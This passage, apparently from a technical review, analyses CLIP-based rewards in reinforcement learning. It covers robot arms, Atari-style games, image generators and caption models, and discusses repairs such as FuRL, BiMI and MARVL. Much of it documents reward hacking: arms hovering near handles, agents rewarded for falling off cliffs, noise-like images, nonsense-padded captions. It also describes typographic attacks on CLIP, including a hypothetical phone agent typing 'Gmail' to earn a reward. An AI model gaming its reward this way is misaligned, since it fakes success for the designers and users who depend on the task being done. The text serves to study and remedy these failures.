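In robot tasks, the sentence is often simple and the picture is the difficult part. Zhou and colleagues mapped CLIP's embeddings of Meta-World scenes using t-SNE, which places similar embeddings close together on a flat map, and found that they clustered by camera angle. The embeddings may still contain information about the task, and a fixed camera would affect every frame in much the same way. But when Zhou and colleagues switched cameras every five steps during an expert's run, the reward fluctuated drastically. A real robot whose camera shakes or is mounted on its wrist would face a milder form of this problem.

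The weak match between the pictures and their own instructions is more worrying. The five tasks were pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, pushing an object and opening a window. Telling a drawer from a window ought to be much easier than telling an open drawer from a nearly open one. The result may have been worse because the text gave instructions instead of descriptions, and because all five scenes contain the same arm.

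Zhou and colleagues also derive why a score can fall while the agent makes progress. They split the picture's embedding into a part that changes with progress and an irrelevant part $N$ at right angles to it. If the relevant part has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with the goal, and $N$ is at right angles to the goal as well, the score is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \|N\|^2}}$$

Suppose the arm moves closer to the handle, which raises $c$ from 0.250 to 0.255, but its shadow also moves, which raises $N$ from 0 to 0.25. The score drops to 0.247. In practice, $N$ will seldom be exactly at right angles to the goal. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the goal, which would move the score by another 0.01 up or down. Irrelevant changes can therefore hide progress or be mistaken for it.

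The relevant part of the picture may also be tiny, like the peg in *Reward-Zero*. The peg is about 2 cm in size and takes up about 7 pixels once CLIP has shrunk the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The ViT-B/32 encoder divides the picture into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, so the whole peg fits inside one. Scores for the peg task and for stacking cubes covered a smaller range than scores for opening a drawer.

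The encoder can detect movements smaller than a square, because it receives all the pixels within each square and a moving peg changes them. But the change is small, and it has to persist through every later layer to affect an embedding that describes the entire scene. At the same scale, the 3 cm margin that Meta-World allows for the drawer would be about 10 pixels. *Reward-Zero* recommends ViT-B/16, whose squares are half as wide. Moving the camera closer would help more directly, since it also makes the peg a larger part of the scene that CLIP summarises.

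Unrealistic rendering is another problem, as the experiments with the humanoid and the car in MountainCar showed. But an image embedding can keep the relevant information even when the scene looks artificial. Koishigarina and colleagues could read off colours almost perfectly from the embeddings of computer-generated scenes, some of which contained only simple shapes. In those scenes, CLIP again failed at matching the image with the text.

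### What one frame leaves out

The usual CLIP reward depends only on the current frame, so it misses any distinction that the frame doesn't show. Two episodes that reach the same image receive the same reward at that point, whatever happened before.

If a robot's task is to put a cup in a drawer and shut it, the last frame shows a shut drawer whether or not the cup is inside. If the robot forgets the cup in 30% of its episodes and every episode ends with the same image, no judgement based on that image can be right more than 70% of the time. A larger encoder or better captions would not change this. Rewarding earlier frames for matching "a cup in an open drawer" would encourage the robot to put the cup in, but an agent that receives the score at every step could then earn more reward by never shutting the drawer.

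CLIP scores also don't distinguish between different causes of the same outcome. A drawer may be open because the robot pulled the handle, because it tipped the cabinet forward, or because someone had left it open. The cause doesn't matter if the designer only cares whether the drawer is open, but it does if the robot is supposed to learn a skill that also works on a heavier cabinet.

A frame also cannot show whether a state will last. A cube may rest on another cube or stay there only because the gripper is still holding it, with the fingers hidden behind it. Summing the reward over many steps helps, because a stack stops adding reward once it collapses. The sum still doesn't capture the order of events, since adding up single-frame scores gives the same total in any order, apart from discounting.

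Scoring several frames together can distinguish opening a drawer from closing it only if the method keeps the frames in order. For the videos in NegBench, Alhamoud and colleagues averaged the embeddings of four frames. Reversing the frames doesn't change the average, so a video of a drawer opening would get the same score with every sentence as the same video played backwards, which shows the drawer closing. Even with a video encoder such as the one in *RoboCLIP*, whether the score reflects the direction of movement depends on training, particularly on how often the encoder had to distinguish descriptions of opening from descriptions of closing.

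## What happens when the score is maximised

A CLIP score that confuses two states does little harm until an agent trains on it. Training makes the agent repeat whatever earned reward, including failures that happened to score well. The scoring errors may act as noise, so the agent needs more attempts to learn what works. The agent may also settle on a failure that looks like success and is easier to reach. Or it may exploit the score by producing images or behaviour that score very highly but have little to do with the task. Researchers have found all three outcomes, but the clearest examples of exploitation come from image and caption generators, not robots.

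### Robot arms that stop short

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards on ten Meta-World tasks. Most of its experiments use LIV, the relative of CLIP trained on videos to score how close each frame is to a goal, so one might expect its scores to follow progress better than CLIP's. During an expert's run with the instruction "press a button from the top", the score reflected some aspects of the task but did not rise steadily as the gripper approached the button.

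Fu and colleagues also plotted the scores of 50 runs for an expert, a random policy and a half-trained policy that could move the arm but never completed the task. The half-trained policy's scores overlapped heavily with the expert's, and at some points they matched or exceeded the score the expert got when it succeeded. This overlap matters more than the results for the random policy, whose arm barely left its starting position, because an agent that is learning soon behaves like the half-trained one.

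Two robot arms trained to maximise the score never touched the handles they needed to move. One had to close a window, and it moved close to the window and stopped. The other had to open a door, and it went to roughly where the gripper would be after opening the door and stayed there. The second arm had apparently reproduced the part of a successful final image that was easiest to change, its own position.

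According to the paper's text, these arms received only the similarity score as a reward, but according to a figure caption they also received the sparse task reward. The discrepancy makes no difference for the door, because the arm never opened it and so never received the task reward.

Fu and colleagues gave the score a weight of 0.05 when they combined the two rewards, so it could add or subtract at most 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for success. Under this reward, waiting beside a shut door is clearly worse than opening it. But an agent that has never opened the door can't learn this, and the score rewards it for staying where it is. So even when the policy that maximises a reward completes the task, the reward can keep the agent from finding that policy.

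The table gives success rates over five runs per task.

| Task | Sparse reward only | Sparse reward and LIV score | Sparse reward and CLIP score | Similarity score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Close a window | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 37% | 28% | 38% | 0% |

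The last column shows the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, apparently also with LIV as the encoder. It failed at every task, including closing a drawer, which agents with only the sparse reward learned every time. This is the most direct evidence so far about the drawer task, and it is discouraging. However, the experiment did not test the method at its best. The sentences were commands such as "Open a drawer", and training lasted 1 million steps, a tenth as many as for the kneeling humanoid, which also needed realistic colours and a very large encoder.

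The table is weaker evidence that adding a similarity score to a sparse reward does harm. LIV lowered the average from 37% to 28%, but plain CLIP left it almost unchanged, and with CLIP the arm opened the door in three of five runs. With so few runs, the drop from 20% to 0% for opening a drawer could come from a single run.

Models that do not use cosine similarity also misjudge near misses. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a generative model that Google DeepMind designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that ended its run holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a generative model's judgements of a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the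 task.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied longer tasks in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps and collects keys and treasure. In the Minigrid task, the agent has to touch several objects in the right order. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft.

Each game came with a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". The agent received the game's own sparse reward plus a reward for how similar its behaviour was to the current instruction. Once it had collected 2 points for one instruction, it moved on to the next. An agent could therefore move on without following the instruction, by collecting many small rewards for the wrong behaviour.

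The researchers tested Pixl2R, a reward model that takes only the latest frame as input, and ELLM-, which takes several. Both used CLIP encoders fine-tuned on examples of expert play (80,000 for Minigrid and Crafter, about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge), so the results are not for zero-shot CLIP. Fine-tuning should have helped, since the games look nothing like photographs.

Before training any agents, Huang and colleagues corrupted matching pairs of gameplay and instructions by reversing the frames, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two stretches of gameplay, or cutting off part of the gameplay or the text. The corrupted pairs still scored high, even though the encoders had been fine-tuned with similar pairs as negative examples. Other researchers found similar results for negation and word order in captions.

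Some spoiled pairs should still score high, however. In one version, the agent carries out two instructions and the text mentions only the first, so the agent has done what the text asks. Playing the video in reverse is a better test, but only for the model that takes several frames as input.

During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected rewards across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, agents often received rewards before reaching the goal, and often received none when they reached it. The researchers attribute the missing rewards to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which are unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

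They compared these agents with others that received a novelty reward, which is given for observations the agent has not made before. The numbers below combine success rates on the separate steps of each game, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, one frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
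| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and similarity, one frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and similarity, several frames | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Minigrid. The one-frame similarity reward halved the result compared with no added reward and cut the result with novelty from 55.5 to 17.3. The gap between 19.4 and 24.9 is less certain because the reported spread for the several-frame result is about 10 points.

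The other two games add little evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the agents did about equally badly after training for 8 million frames, and mastering the game takes about a billion. In Crafter, the instructions were a handicap, since a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond doesn't help an agent under attack by zombies. Even a reward that perfectly detected when each instruction had been followed might have made the agent worse at the game.

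The fine-tuned encoders had looked much better on held-out examples than they did in training. Huang and colleagues report a precision of 98% and a recall of 97% for the several-frame Crafter model. These figures don't fit the F1 score of 0.85 in the same table. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an F1 of 0.85 with a recall of 97% would imply a precision of about 76%.

Even a detector that really was that good could fail in a game with rare successes. Suppose it accepts 97% of successes and 1% of failures. If half of the examples are successes, its precision is 99%. If only one frame in 1,000 is a success, its precision is

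$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.001}{0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

so more than nine in ten rewards go to failures. An agent at the start of training is in the second situation, and it will then repeat whatever those rewards taught it.

### False rewards and missing rewards

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding wrong behaviour (a false positive) does more damage than failing to reward correct behaviour (a false negative). A false negative leaves the agent roughly where it would have been without the extra reward, but an agent rewarded for a wrong step will tend to repeat it and then collect less of the experience that would correct the mistake.

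Their theoretical argument treats the added reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of the true value $V^*(s)$, the most reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. They use an earlier result by Cheng and colleagues, which limits how much the agent can lose because it trains on a modified reward:

$$\text{bias} \leq (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1} \gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

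$\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and a lower $\beta$ gives the estimate more influence. $\tilde V^*$ is the best value under the modified reward. The first sum is taken along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$ and grows when the estimates there are too low. The second is taken along the path of the agent's policy $\pi$ and grows when the estimates there are too high. Training can increase the second sum further because the agent moves towards states with high estimates, whereas the best policy's path stays the same. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates.

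The intuition is plausible, but the proof does not establish it for their rewards. To keep the second sum from adding to the loss, the proof needs the estimate to be "pessimistic", which means that in every state

$$\max_a\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \geq h(s)$$

In their construction, $h$ is positive only in states that complete an instruction and zero everywhere else. Suppose grabbing a key brings the agent to a state where $h = 0.9$, which is also the state's true value, and $h$ is zero in the next state. If the game gives no reward at that step, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.9, so the condition fails even though $h$ overestimates nothing. The result also gives only an upper limit on the loss, and a higher limit need not mean a higher loss.

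In one experiment, the researchers used the game's internal state to build a perfect reward, then made two flawed versions of it. One left out some percentage of the correct rewards. The other kept all the correct rewards but added one-time false rewards of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' results more than the missing ones did.

This comparison is unfair even though the percentages are equal. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten correct rewards of 1 point each, damaging 10% would remove one correct reward in the first version and add 100 false ones in the second. Together, the false rewards would be worth 10 points, as much as all the correct ones.

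A second experiment uses three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to leave through a specified door. The last column shows the area under the learning curve, which is larger if the agent learns sooner.

| Added rewards | Agents that reached the exit | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | all failed |
| Perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
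| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty and small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Agents rewarded for getting near a target were also rewarded when they fell off a cliff close to it. When the reward no longer depended on the order of the instructions, agents kept following the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key. The reward correctly detected that they were at the door, but being there was no use until they could open it.

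Huang and colleagues treat training with only a novelty reward as the extreme case of false negatives, in which the agent never receives the instruction reward. By that comparison, missing every instruction reward did little harm, while small or badly timed false rewards did a lot. This is fairly strong evidence for their view, at least when a novelty reward is already present.

Without the novelty reward, the result was the opposite. Agents with a perfect instruction reward always reached the exit, and agents with no added reward never did. Missing rewards do little harm only if something else leads the agent to the goal. When CLIP is the only source of reward, as in the humanoid experiments, an agent cannot learn successful behaviour that CLIP scores low.

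The novelty agents also learned faster than those with only the perfect instruction reward because they took a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope, while the instructions sent the other agents down a ladder and over a conveyor belt. Some of the advantage of novelty over instruction rewards may therefore be unrelated to errors in the score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with extremely sparse rewards and that this may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In easier tasks, a reward for partly correct behaviour may help the agent to explore.

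### Images that match no picture

A robot can change its CLIP score only by moving the camera or the things in front of it, while a program that controls every pixel has far more freedom. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that using the usual method to adjust an image's pixels to raise its score for "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" produces an image that looks entirely like noise. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from a grey image and also gets uninterpretable pictures with ordinary encoders.

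One image can score well for many unrelated descriptions. *FoCLIP* (2025) presents images each optimised for 25 to 100 object classes at once, and their average similarity fell only slightly as the number of classes grew. An image can therefore get a very high score without containing anything a person would recognise as a match.

Image generators are a less extreme case, because they have learned to produce natural pictures. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of making such a generator follow a caption. Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. In CLIP guidance, each step also moves the picture in the direction that raises its CLIP score:

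$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x}\big(f(x) \cdot g(c)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean image the generator would produce at that step without guidance, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $s$ is the guidance strength. The alternative, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between what the generator predicts with and without the caption, and doesn't use CLIP.

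Nichol and colleagues found that CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the pictures from classifier-free guidance. For the human comparison, they ran each method at the guidance strength people liked best. Based on the resulting Elo ratings, classifier-free guidance would be expected to win about 71% of comparisons on realism and 62% on how well the picture matches its caption.

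Pictures made with CLIP guidance would win about 69% of comparisons with unguided pictures on matching the caption, but only 52% on realism. So raising the score improved the match at first, but further increases did not bring the improvement expected from the higher scores. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the guided pictures exploited flaws in CLIP.

Nichol and colleagues evaluated the pictures with a different CLIP model from the one that guided them. They had trained the guiding model themselves, on noisy pictures and partly different data. If their suspicion is right, the two models still shared flaws, so a designer who checks one CLIP reward with another CLIP model may miss the problem.

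### Captions with nonsense at the end

The text side of CLIP can be exploited too. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), researchers at the University of North Carolina and Adobe trained a program to caption photographs, using CLIPScore as the reward. The program had already learned to imitate people's captions, and the new training raised its average CLIPScore from 0.758 to 0.860. CLIPScore is the raw CLIP score multiplied by 2.5, so the raw scores were about 0.303 and 0.344.

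The captions became more specific. When the researchers used CLIP to search for each photo by its caption, the right photo came first 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for captions written by people. But many captions repeated words or ended in nonsense, such as "motion position area motionn" at the end of a description of planes outside an airport window. The program's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording follows people's captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2.

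Part of that fall is harmless, because people often left out details that the program mentioned. In a separate test, its captions contained 20.8% of the words people used to describe a picture's background, up from 11.6%. The reward therefore made the captions both more informative and less readable. The search test could not detect the loss of readability, because it used the same CLIP model as the metric.

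CLIP's training probably penalises garbled text as little as it penalises the wrong word order. If adding "motion" to a caption raises the score slightly, nothing in the reward stops the program from adding it.

### Generators trained on people's preferences

Most recent work on image generators uses models derived from CLIP. One is HPS, the Human Preference Score, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which pictures people prefer. The evidence suggests that this fine-tuning does not remove the flaws that a program can exploit.

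Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. With HPS as the reward, the pictures scored higher on HPS and on a measure of beauty, but lower on measures of whether they contained the right objects in the right arrangement. The pictures became oversaturated, and some showed duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets. Similar distortions appeared when the reward was an object detector or a generative model that judged how well picture and prompt matched, so they are not unique to CLIP.

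The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of pictures with such a distortion in only one picture of each pair. HPS was higher for the undistorted picture in 108 pairs, or 53%, hardly better than chance. Another score built on CLIP's features, which predicts how attractive a picture is, was higher for the undistorted picture in only 42%. A generator could therefore distort objects with little or no loss of reward.

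Training on HPS also raised ratings on a separate benchmark, from 0.355 to 0.452 for realism and from 0.242 to 0.296 for consistency with the prompt. A program can exploit a reward in some respects while improving in others, and whether the result counts as a success depends on what the researchers measure.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that the HPS score often rises while other measures and visible quality get worse. In *VARD* (2025), generators trained on HPS could collapse into producing nearly uniform, poor-quality pictures. These results suggest that better image generators have not solved the problem, and may be more effective at finding images that the reward overrates.

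### Words in the picture

CLIP can recognise written words in images because captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture. This helps it match images to captions, but it also lets someone change a score by putting text in the image. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) calls this a typographic attack. In one of its examples, the word "iPod" appears eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gives the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

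At a logit scale of 100, those probabilities correspond to a difference in CLIP scores of

$$\frac{1}{100}\,\ln\frac{95.5}{0.2} \approx 0.062$$

which is three times the gap between the open and shut drawers in the earlier invented example. The attack also works on real objects. According to The Decoder, CLIP took an apple for an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note with that word, and a dog for a pizza when it included the word "pizza".

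For classification, one can add a label such as "an apple with a note that reads iPod", which describes the picture better than "an iPod" does, but a raw CLIP reward uses only the goal sentence. If a note that reads "open drawer" scores higher than an open drawer, an agent has an incentive to hold up the note. No such behaviour was reported in the robot experiments described so far, and their simulated scenes probably contained no text. It is more plausible on a phone, where an agent with the goal of opening Gmail could type "Gmail" into a search box, and the screen might well resemble a screenshot of the app closely enough to earn the reward.

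### Telling the failures apart

Similarity scores plotted over a robot's run often look noisy. Ordinary noise does limited harm because it averages out. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of 100 scores would have a standard error of 0.001, so an agent could still detect a difference of 0.02, though it would need more experience to do so.

CLIP always gives the same picture the same score, so averaging over repeated visits does not remove its errors. If a certain shadow adds 0.01 to the score, an agent that can return to that picture and stay there will keep receiving the extra reward. An error that looks like noise along an expert's run can therefore become a near miss or an exploit once an agent trains on the score.

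Further training helps to distinguish these failures. An agent hindered only by noise should keep improving. An agent that has settled on a near miss will stay there unless it happens to discover real success and that success earns a higher reward. If the agent is exploiting the score, more training will usually increase its reward and make the result worse.

By this test, the arms at the window and the door are near misses, as are the agents that waited at the exit in Montezuma's Revenge without a key, since even with the novelty reward they seldom got out within the training budget. The Minigrid results look more like noise because rewards arrived too early or not at all, though only longer training could confirm this. The noise-like images, the garbled captions and the collapse of generators trained on HPS are exploitation.

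If an agent earns more by hovering only because the episode continues, its behaviour falls between a near miss and exploitation. The flaw is in how the designer turned scores into rewards, so a better encoder might not change the agent's behaviour at all.

### Why some studies saw no exploitation

Short training is one reason Baumli and colleagues saw no fall in the true return. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the run with HPS began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so they would have missed the collapse if they had stopped at 1,000. Their runs with other rewards continued for about 3,000 steps.

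Some researchers deliberately stop training early. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports that HPS occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, but that stopping early still produced a generator whose images had fewer distortions and matched their captions better. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that stopping early does not remove the cause of the problem. That may be acceptable for a practical system, but developers need some other way to decide when to stop, because the reward keeps rising.

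Thresholds also limit exploitation. With the yes-or-no reward of Baumli and colleagues, an agent gains nothing by replacing an ordinary success with a strange picture that scores even higher, whereas the raw score would reward the change. But a threshold doesn't protect against a near miss that passes it. If such a state is easier to reach than success, the agent will reach it sooner and, with discounting, receive a higher return.

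The range of states an agent can reach probably matters most. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and a program that can set each one independently has an enormous number of ways to raise the score. Meta-World, by contrast, describes the whole situation of its robot arm with 39 numbers. The arm can produce only pictures of itself and a few objects, so it can't produce most of the images that fool CLIP.

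Experiments with images support this explanation. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also raises an image's CLIP score directly, but builds the image from layers at many resolutions, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. The results look much more like natural pictures. Part of the improvement may come from the method's use of several CLIP models and altered copies of each image. But in a test on one sentence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* finds that small random changes to the pixels during optimisation produce only a hint of structure, while the full set of resolutions produces a recognisable picture.

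Choosing among finished pictures restricts a program even more. Nichol and colleagues compared their generator with OpenAI's earlier DALL-E. In some comparisons, CLIP first picked the best of DALL-E's pictures for each caption (from 256 in the published samples). Without this selection, people preferred the new generator's match to the caption 83% of the time. With it, the figure fell to 71%, so people also found the pictures CLIP picked better. CLIP was more reliable for choosing among ordinary pictures than for shaping them.

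Another reward can also help guide the agent. In *Reward-Zero*, the walking robot already had a dense reward that led it to the target, so an inaccurate CLIP score was less likely to misdirect it. Fu and colleagues found that giving the similarity score a large weight usually made their agents perform worse, even after they had adapted the encoder's output to the task.

The humanoid that learned to kneel is harder to explain in these terms. It trained for 10 million steps with the raw score as its only reward, and it could take many poses. The simplest explanation is that, for this sentence and this encoder, no pose it could easily find scored higher than kneeling. The result may not hold in a room with more objects or with a camera the robot can move.

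## Repairs and replacements, and what they show about the cause

Attempts to repair CLIP rewards also test explanations of why they fail. If a robot arm stops short of a handle because CLIP never learned to distinguish arrangements of objects, training CLIP on arrangements should help. If it stops there because wrong rewards accumulate, a stricter rule for giving rewards should help even with the same encoder. But most repairs change several things at once, and many give the agent information that the goal sentence does not contain, so a higher success rate seldom shows which explanation is right.

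### Teaching CLIP the missing distinctions

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) tested the raw CLIP score as a reward in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*. An agent learned to balance a simulated double pendulum but failed to push two pucks together, stack one block on another, or place a block to the right of another. In a series of pictures in which a blue object approached a yellow one, the score for text describing them as close rose at first but dipped in the picture where they were closest.

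They then kept CLIP's architecture and contrastive loss and changed the training data. The new pictures showed randomly placed objects and an arm making random movements. To caption them, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. CLIP could not judge how the blocks were arranged, but its highlights showed where each block was. Simple rules turned these positions into captions. For example, object 1 is "on top of" object 2 if

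$$|x_1 - x_2| < \epsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_2 < y_1 < y_2 + \epsilon_2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are pixel coordinates and the two $\epsilon$ are small thresholds. A batch now contained many pictures of the same few objects with captions that differed mainly in the arrangement, which random batches of web images hardly ever do.

With the retrained model, agents learned all three tasks about as well as agents rewarded using the objects' true positions. Training the encoders from scratch on the new pictures also worked. This is good evidence that the captions caused the problem, and that a contrastive loss with one embedding per picture can represent a spatial relation, at least with only two or three objects in view.

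Mahmoudieh and colleagues also replaced the retrained model's raw score with a binary reward, which worked better. The agent received 1 if the goal sentence scored higher than a set of negative sentences, and 0 otherwise. They did not report using this rule with the original CLIP, so part of the improvement may come from the rule rather than the retraining. The rule probably doesn't explain the success at placing a block on the right, because CLIP does no better than chance at telling left from right.

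The designer must also know the objects' names in advance and set thresholds that define "close to" or "on top of", much as in a success test. Some relations need a second or third camera view. An open drawer or a closed door is a state of one object rather than a relation between two, and the paper leaves such states to future work.

MineCLIP applies the same remedy on a larger scale, using narrated Minecraft videos instead of generated captions. Agents trained with it learned to hunt cows, which suggests that a CLIP-style score can work in a world that looks nothing like a photograph. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, object that this approach needs a lot of labelled data from each environment. Minecraft's many players already produce narrated videos, but few such videos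 exist for tasks like opening a drawer.

Training on data from the right setting is not always enough. The encoders that Huang and colleagues tested had learned from expert play of the same games, yet they still rewarded an agent for falling off a cliff. Expert play seldom includes such falls, whereas the random pictures of blocks showed many wrong arrangements, each with a correct caption.

### Learning from the agent's own failures

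FuRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, obtains such failures from the agent itself. It leaves the encoders unchanged and adds a small two-layer network, or head, after each one. The reward is the cosine similarity between the outputs of the two heads. For a frame $o^p$ from a successful episode and a frame $o^n$ from a failed one, the heads learn from a ranking loss:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; r(o^n) - r(o^p) + \delta\big)$$

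Suppose the margin $\delta$ is 0.05, an open drawer scores 0.27 and a gripper hovering at the handle scores 0.28. The loss is then 0.06, and it reaches zero only when the open drawer scores at least 0.05 higher than the hovering gripper. A second term trains the model to score later frames of a successful episode above earlier ones.

An arm stuck beside the handle never produces a successful episode to learn from. FuRL therefore trains a second agent on the sparse task reward alone, and the two agents take turns controlling the arm within an episode. Until the first success, the heads can learn by ranking failed frames according to how close their image embeddings are to a goal image's embedding.

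The table adds these parts one at a time, with LIV as the encoder and five runs per task.

| Training | Average of ten Meta-World tasks | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 37% | 20% |
| Sparse reward and similarity score | 28% | 0% |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54% | 40% |
| The same, with learned heads | 70% | 80% |
| The same, with a goal picture | 76% | 80% |

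Taking turns accounts for 26 of the 48 points gained over the plain similarity score, though it doesn't change the score itself. More than half of the improvement therefore came from helping the agent escape near misses. The heads and the goal picture added the other 22 points. With CLIP in place of LIV, the full method raised the average from 38% to 70%. No version learned to insert a peg or to pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

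The heads receive only the final embeddings, so if they make the score more accurate, the embeddings must contain useful information that the plain cosine misses. This agrees with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that a single matrix restored most of CLIP's ability to match colours to objects.

However, Fu and colleagues trained the heads separately for each task, and the sentence never changes within a task, so the text head can only supply one direction to compare every frame with. Any other sentence might have worked as well, so the result is weak evidence that CLIP understood "open a drawer". When they removed the pretrained embeddings, the agent did worse than with full FuRL but still better than with the sparse reward alone.

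FuRL also requires knowing which episodes succeeded. In Meta-World the simulator provides this, but in a real kitchen someone would have to build a detector for open drawers, which means specifying part of the intended reward by hand. The method is most useful when success is easy to detect but hard to achieve.

### Paying once, above a threshold

Huang and colleagues left their encoders as they were and changed when the agent gets paid. Their reward, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), is

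$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l \mid \tau) \geq \hat q\,] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

Here $p(l \mid \tau)$ is the similarity score for instruction $l$ and the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn this reward only once per instruction, so hovering earns no additional reward.

$p(l)$ is the share of steps at which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold. An instruction that seemed fulfilled at 40% of steps gives a reward of 0.6, and one at 2% gives 0.98. This correction resembles pointwise mutual information, which an ideal CLIP score would measure, but it uses how often the match occurs in the agent's own behaviour instead of on the web.

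The researchers set the threshold $\hat q$ from examples of real successes so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, pass. This limits missed successes, but the number of false successes depends on how well the scores separate success from failure. In the earlier invented example, open drawers score 0.26 on average and shut ones 0.24, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 90% of open drawers pass a threshold of 0.247, but so do about 24% of frames with a shut drawer. If scores varied independently between frames, an agent would collect its one-time reward after about four frames without touching the drawer.

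The table shows the results for the model that scores single frames. The first three rows repeat earlier results for comparison.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
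| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, giving the reward only once, when the score passed a threshold, raised the result from 12.4 to 31.2 with the same encoder. This supports the diagnosis that repeated false rewards caused much of the poor performance. Combining BiMI with a novelty reward gave 57.7, barely more than novelty alone, so the repair mostly stopped the instructions from hurting performance. The instructions were useful in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination did clearly better than novelty alone and the agent picked up the key in the first room more often.

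In Crafter, even with BiMI and novelty, the agent did worse than with no added reward, as one would expect if the instructions themselves hurt performance.

### Removing the camera angle and other distractions

MARVL (Zhou and colleagues) addresses CLIP's sensitivity to the camera and its scores' failure to rise with progress. It trains two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one to represent the scene and the other the viewpoint, on 500 Meta-World pictures that show the same scenes from different angles. A decoder is trained to combine the scene code from one picture with the viewpoint code from another and reconstruct the matching view. This works only if each code leaves out what the other should contain. The reward uses only the scene encoder.

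After this training, pictures clustered by task instead of by camera angle, and the reward stayed steady when the researchers switched cameras every five steps. Agents also did worse without the new encoder. The training included a contrastive loss that matches each picture with its task's instruction, so ordinary adaptation to the simulator may explain part of the gain. But the encoder also helped in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot, even though it wasn't trained on any pictures from it.

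That contrastive loss could not have taught the encoder what success looks like, because the pictures came from random movements and most of those paired with the drawer instruction presumably showed a shut drawer. Information about success must come from MARVL's next step, which uses pictures of the start and the goal.

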